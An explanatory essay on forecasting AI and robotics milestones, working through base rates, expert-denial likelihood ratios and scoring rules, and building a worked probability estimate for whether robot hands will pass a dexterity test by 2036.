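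If forecasters know only how often something has happened, they can get a starting estimate of its yearly chance from a formula by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After s successes in n tries, he put the chance of success on the next try at (s + 1)/(n + 2). From 2000 to 2025, mathematicians solved one of the seven Millennium problems. Treating each of those 26 years as a try gives a chance of 2/28, or about 7 per cent, that they will solve another in 2026.

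Then, between September and November 2026, OpenAI published its proof on Navier–Stokes, and Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Laplace's formula assumes that next year will be like the earlier ones, but this year was different because AI systems had become able to do research mathematics. A forecaster who knew about the summer's results had good reason to choose a probability well above 7 per cent. The formula's result also depends on when the count begins. Ten years of failure give a chance of 1 in 12 for the next year, and 70 years give 1 in 72, so counting from the first computers gives a much lower probability than counting from the first system that had any hope of succeeding.

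A measured trend is better than a bare count. If the best score on a benchmark is 30 points short of some threshold and rising by 10 points a year, the trend reaches the threshold in three years. If the errors in past projections of this kind have a standard deviation of about two years, the chance of crossing is roughly 16 per cent within one year, 50 per cent within three and 84 per cent within five. The yearly chance rises as the gap closes, so a constant rate would overstate the chance in the first year and understate it in later ones.

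### How much a confident expert should count

An expert's denial is also evidence, and its weight depends first on her record with claims that specified a date. Armstrong and colleagues reproduce a list by the psychologist James Shanteau of conditions that help experts, including repetition, quick feedback, problems they can break into parts and results they can analyse objectively. Forecasts of what AI will do next decade meet few of these conditions. But an expert can improve her position by breaking the question into parts, and Armstrong and colleagues think the best predictions probably come from models that do this. To avoid being swayed by a forecaster's fame, they suggest imagining that someone else, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury, made the prediction and checking whether it is still convincing.

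The expert's knowledge should also closely match the question. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had proved the first half of another Millennium problem, which asks whether Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four fundamental forces, is logically sound. The second half, the "mass gap", is to show that the theory predicts no massless particles. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, said of the second half, "my guess is that it's pretty far off", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Few people know the problem better, but the date of a proof also depends on how fast AI improves, and Witten has no special authority on that. A forecaster can rely on him for the difficulty of the problem and on someone else for the speed of AI progress.

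Several experts who agree may be little more informative than one. If n experts make errors of similar size, and the correlation between any two experts' errors is r, their average estimate is as informative as that of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5, ten experts are less informative than two independent ones. Experts' errors could easily be that correlated if they read the same papers, work on the same systems and discuss them with each other.

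Suppose that over her career an expert commented on whether each of 100 things would happen by a stated date. Of these, 40 happened and 60 did not. She had said "no" to 30 of the 40 that happened and 54 of the 60 that did not. So 30 of her 84 denials were wrong, more than a third, and a critic could make a long list of them.

She now denies something that a forecaster had given a 20 per cent chance. The likelihood ratio is the share she denied of the things that happened (30/40) divided by the share she denied of the things that did not (54/60). That is 0.75 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.83. Odds of 1 to 4 become 0.21 to 1, so her denial lowers the forecast only slightly, from 20 to 17 per cent. If she had denied only 4 of the 40 things that happened, the ratio would be 0.11 and the forecast would fall to about 3 per cent.

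An expert's denials are evidence *for* an event only if she denied a larger share of the things that happened than of the things that did not. Such experts may exist, but a list of their failed denials is not enough to identify them. Forecasters also need to know which denials held up and when the experts made no denial.

### Scoring the forecast afterwards

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament estimated how likely AI was to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which it did. Their forecasts can be graded with two common scores.

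| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Log score | 3.77 | 2.45 |
| Squared error | 0.95 | 0.84 |

The squared error is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who said 50 per cent would have scored 0.69 on the first measure and 0.25 on the second, so both groups did badly.

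The two measures treat extreme forecasts differently. Squared error cannot exceed 1, so a forecast of zero would have scored only slightly worse than the forecast of 2.3 per cent. The log score depends on ratios. The experts gave the result 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did, and the gap of 1.32 between their log scores is the natural logarithm of that ratio. The log score is the better measure when mistaking "very unlikely" for "impossible" would have serious consequences, as it would for someone who plans for disasters.

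This does not show that the superforecasters were badly calibrated, because calibration is a property of many forecasts together. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 2.3 per cent to each of 50 unrelated events, there is a 69 per cent chance that at least one of them happens. The chance of four or more happening is about 3 per cent, so if that many did, she should start to doubt her calibration. These calculations assume that the events are unrelated, but the tournament's four questions about AI were related.

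One result can still be a reason to trust one forecaster more than another. Someone who thought beforehand that either group was equally likely to have the better probability for the Olympiad should now favour the experts by 3.7 to 1, which is a 79 per cent chance that their probability was the better one. But the lower forecast would have scored better if AI had missed the gold medal. It also scores better on average whenever the true chance of a gold medal is below about 4.8 per cent, and nobody can work out the true chance from one result.

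### Reading a denial as a sign of success

Treating every "impossible" as a sign that success is close would be an overcorrection to the events of autumn 2026. James Maynard saw no pathway to the Riemann hypothesis in August, and there was a proof in November. But generalizing from that case would mean reading Witten's guess about the mass gap as a sign that a proof will arrive by spring, which doesn't follow.

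Witten's reason, however, concerns this particular problem, not machines in general. The proof of the first half builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Witten believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban could have finished that half by the 1990s, but that there are no comparable techniques to build on for the mass gap. He may be wrong, and Mint quotes him as adding that he risks sounding foolish. But a forecaster who disagrees with him should be able to point to a promising method, or to AI systems that have solved comparable problems without one.

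Even if one in three claims that AI cannot do something fails within ten years, the chance that a given claim fails next year is only about 4 per cent. A forecaster who gives ten events a 90 per cent chance each because experts have ruled them out, and sees two of them happen, gets an average log score of 1.86, where lower is better. A forecaster who gave each event 20 per cent would score 0.50.

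In *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) warns against both mistakes, writing that "things work until they don't" and "things don't work until they do". His example is steam power. An observer could have been too pessimistic about it in 1750 and too optimistic in 1890. People first used steam at scale in 1712, to pump water out of coal mines, and more than 50 years passed before a separate condenser made the engines efficient enough to drive factories. Steam went on to transform ships, railways and electricity generation, but it lost to petrol in cars and never suited aeroplanes.

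### Robot hands before 2036

In March 2025, Brooks also predicted that the "deployable dexterity" of humanoid robots "will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", a claim that was still open in December 2026. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) explains that he is forecasting only the ten years to the start of 2036, so he is not saying "never".

"Pathetic" needs resolution criteria. In one version, independent testers would choose 20 everyday hand tasks after a robot has gone on sale to ordinary businesses. The robot passes if it can do at least 16 of them without remote control, succeeding 90 per cent of the time and taking no more than twice as long as an adult. Forecasters would estimate the probability that some robot passes by 1 January 2036. This version slightly favours Brooks, since a robot could fail the test and still be much better than pathetic.

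Zero is out of the question here. No theorem forbids a dexterous machine, and human hands are physical objects that already do the job.

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 challenges for robots, such as opening doors, peeling an orange and making a peanut butter sandwich. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) reports that the company Physical Intelligence had completed ten of them three and a half months later. Holson called the speed "wild". But its robot succeeded only 52 per cent of the time and took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the tasks. It also needed separate training for them, including 176 successful examples to learn to turn a sock inside out. In January 2026 Holson set harder tasks, such as making a bed, hammering a nail and catching an egg. By early September, apparently nobody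 had announced a solution to any of them.

Other trends in robotics can mislead. In August 2026 a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds. The fastest robot at the previous year's games took more than 20, but faster running is little evidence of progress with hands. The driverless car is a more useful comparison. It took about ten years to get from Google's tests on public roads to Waymo's first limited public service. If robot hands take as long after Physical Intelligence's demonstration, they will reach a limited service at about the end of 2035, which is the deadline. One precedent is weak evidence, and the criteria require more than a limited service. But AI is improving faster than it was in 2010, and the hardware is getting cheaper. According to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*, the average price of a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree fell by 72 per cent between 2023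 and 2025.

A forecaster might therefore choose low rates at first and higher ones later:

| Period | Chance per year | Chance of no success in the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2029 | 1% | 97% |
| 2030–2032 | 3% | 91% |
| 2033–2035 | 8% | 78% |

Multiplying the figures in the last column gives a 69 per cent chance that no robot passes, and so a 31 per cent chance that at least one does. The rates are judgements, and someone else could reasonably halve or double them.

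The argument for a longer wait is that robot hands need inventions nobody has made yet. A human hand has about two dozen ways to move and roughly 17,000 touch sensors, according to Second Thoughts' *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*. Some robot hands have even more ways to move, and some robot fingertips contain thousands of sensors, but no company has made sensors this small that also survive heavy use. Brooks adds that new technologies take decades of sustained work to become practical.

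Hindustan Times reported in December 2026 that the best robot hands now match or surpass the dexterity of a human hand. This conflicts with Second Thoughts less than it seems to, because a hand can be dexterous without being sturdy or sensitive. The same article also says that doing a task once is much easier than doing it hundreds of times a day for years. The report still weakens the claim that the hardware is missing. The argument for that claim also has a gap, since a robot might pass the test with good cameras and fairly crude touch.

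Suppose the forecaster thinks the argument has a 50 per cent chance of being sound, and that a robot has a 3 per cent chance of passing if it is sound and a 31 per cent chance if it is not. The formula gives 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 31, which is 17 per cent.

Brooks has worked in AI and robotics for 50 years, and one of the companies he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, so his expertise is directly relevant. He has published dated predictions since 2018 and reviews them every year. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he graded the last of those with dates before 2030, some of them early, and he thinks they have held up well. Many were unpopular at the time. For example, people took offence in 2018 when he said that electric cars would not reach 30 per cent of US car sales before 2027. In 2025 the share was below 8.5 per cent.

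Brooks grades his own predictions, though, and many of them say only that something will not happen before a certain year, which is easier to get right than an exact date. He predicted, for example, that before 2032 no driverless taxi service in a major US city would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point. Many of Waymo's passengers would say that Waymo already does. Brooks objects that remote staff give the cars instructions when they get stuck, so the companies have not delivered what they promised. He has a fair point about the promise, but an independent grader might still count the prediction as wrong. When Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers check the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions, they found that his assessment of his own record was very inaccurate.

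In 2018 Brooks also expected dexterous robot hands to be generally available no earlier than 2030 and, he hoped, by 2040. That forecast allowed for success before 2036, so he has become more pessimistic since. His current company sells wheeled robots for warehouses and factories, so he has some commercial interest in doubts about humanoids.

Other specialists agree that the problem is hard, including some who would profit from saying otherwise. Theophile Gervet, president of the robotics start-up Genesis AI, told Understanding AI that handling objects is the core unsolved problem in robotics. But he and Brooks are looking at much the same robots, which the forecast already takes into account.

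The forecaster should therefore count Brooks's word only for what his experience adds to his argument. He is generally cautious about robots, so he might well have made this prediction even if good robot hands were on the way. Suppose she puts the chance that he would make it at 65 per cent if they were on the way and 85 per cent if they were not. The likelihood ratio is then 0.76, and her forecast falls from 17 to about 14 per cent. This version of Brooks's claim then has about an 86 per cent chance of holding.

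On the present evidence, reasonable people could put the probability anywhere from about 5 to about 35 per cent. The same steps give about 5 per cent if the forecaster halves the yearly rates and puts 75 per cent trust in the argument, and about 35 per cent if she doubles the rates and puts 25 per cent trust in it. She still has to submit one number for scoring, and she submits 14 per cent.

The strongest early sign that a robot will pass by 2036 would be a robot that does most of Holson's January 2026 tasks nine times out of ten, without separate training for each. If the forecaster thinks this sign is three times as likely in a world where a robot will pass by 2036 as in one where none will, she should raise her forecast from 14 to 33 per cent. Fingertip sensors that survive a year of daily factory work would weaken the argument directly, so she would lower her trust in it and run the formula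 again.

A polished video should barely change her probability. Companies can show the one success in 100 attempts, or have a person control the robot from another room, as Tesla apparently did with its bartending robots in 2024. They would release such videos whether or not good robot hands were coming, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

If no robot has passed by the end of 2029, the chance calculated from the yearly rates falls only from 31 to 29 per cent, because most of it comes from the later years. If Holson's tasks are still unsolved by then, or robots can do them only after hundreds of demonstrations each, she should also cut the rates for those later years. Halving them would lower the 29 per cent to about 15 and her final forecast to roughly 7.
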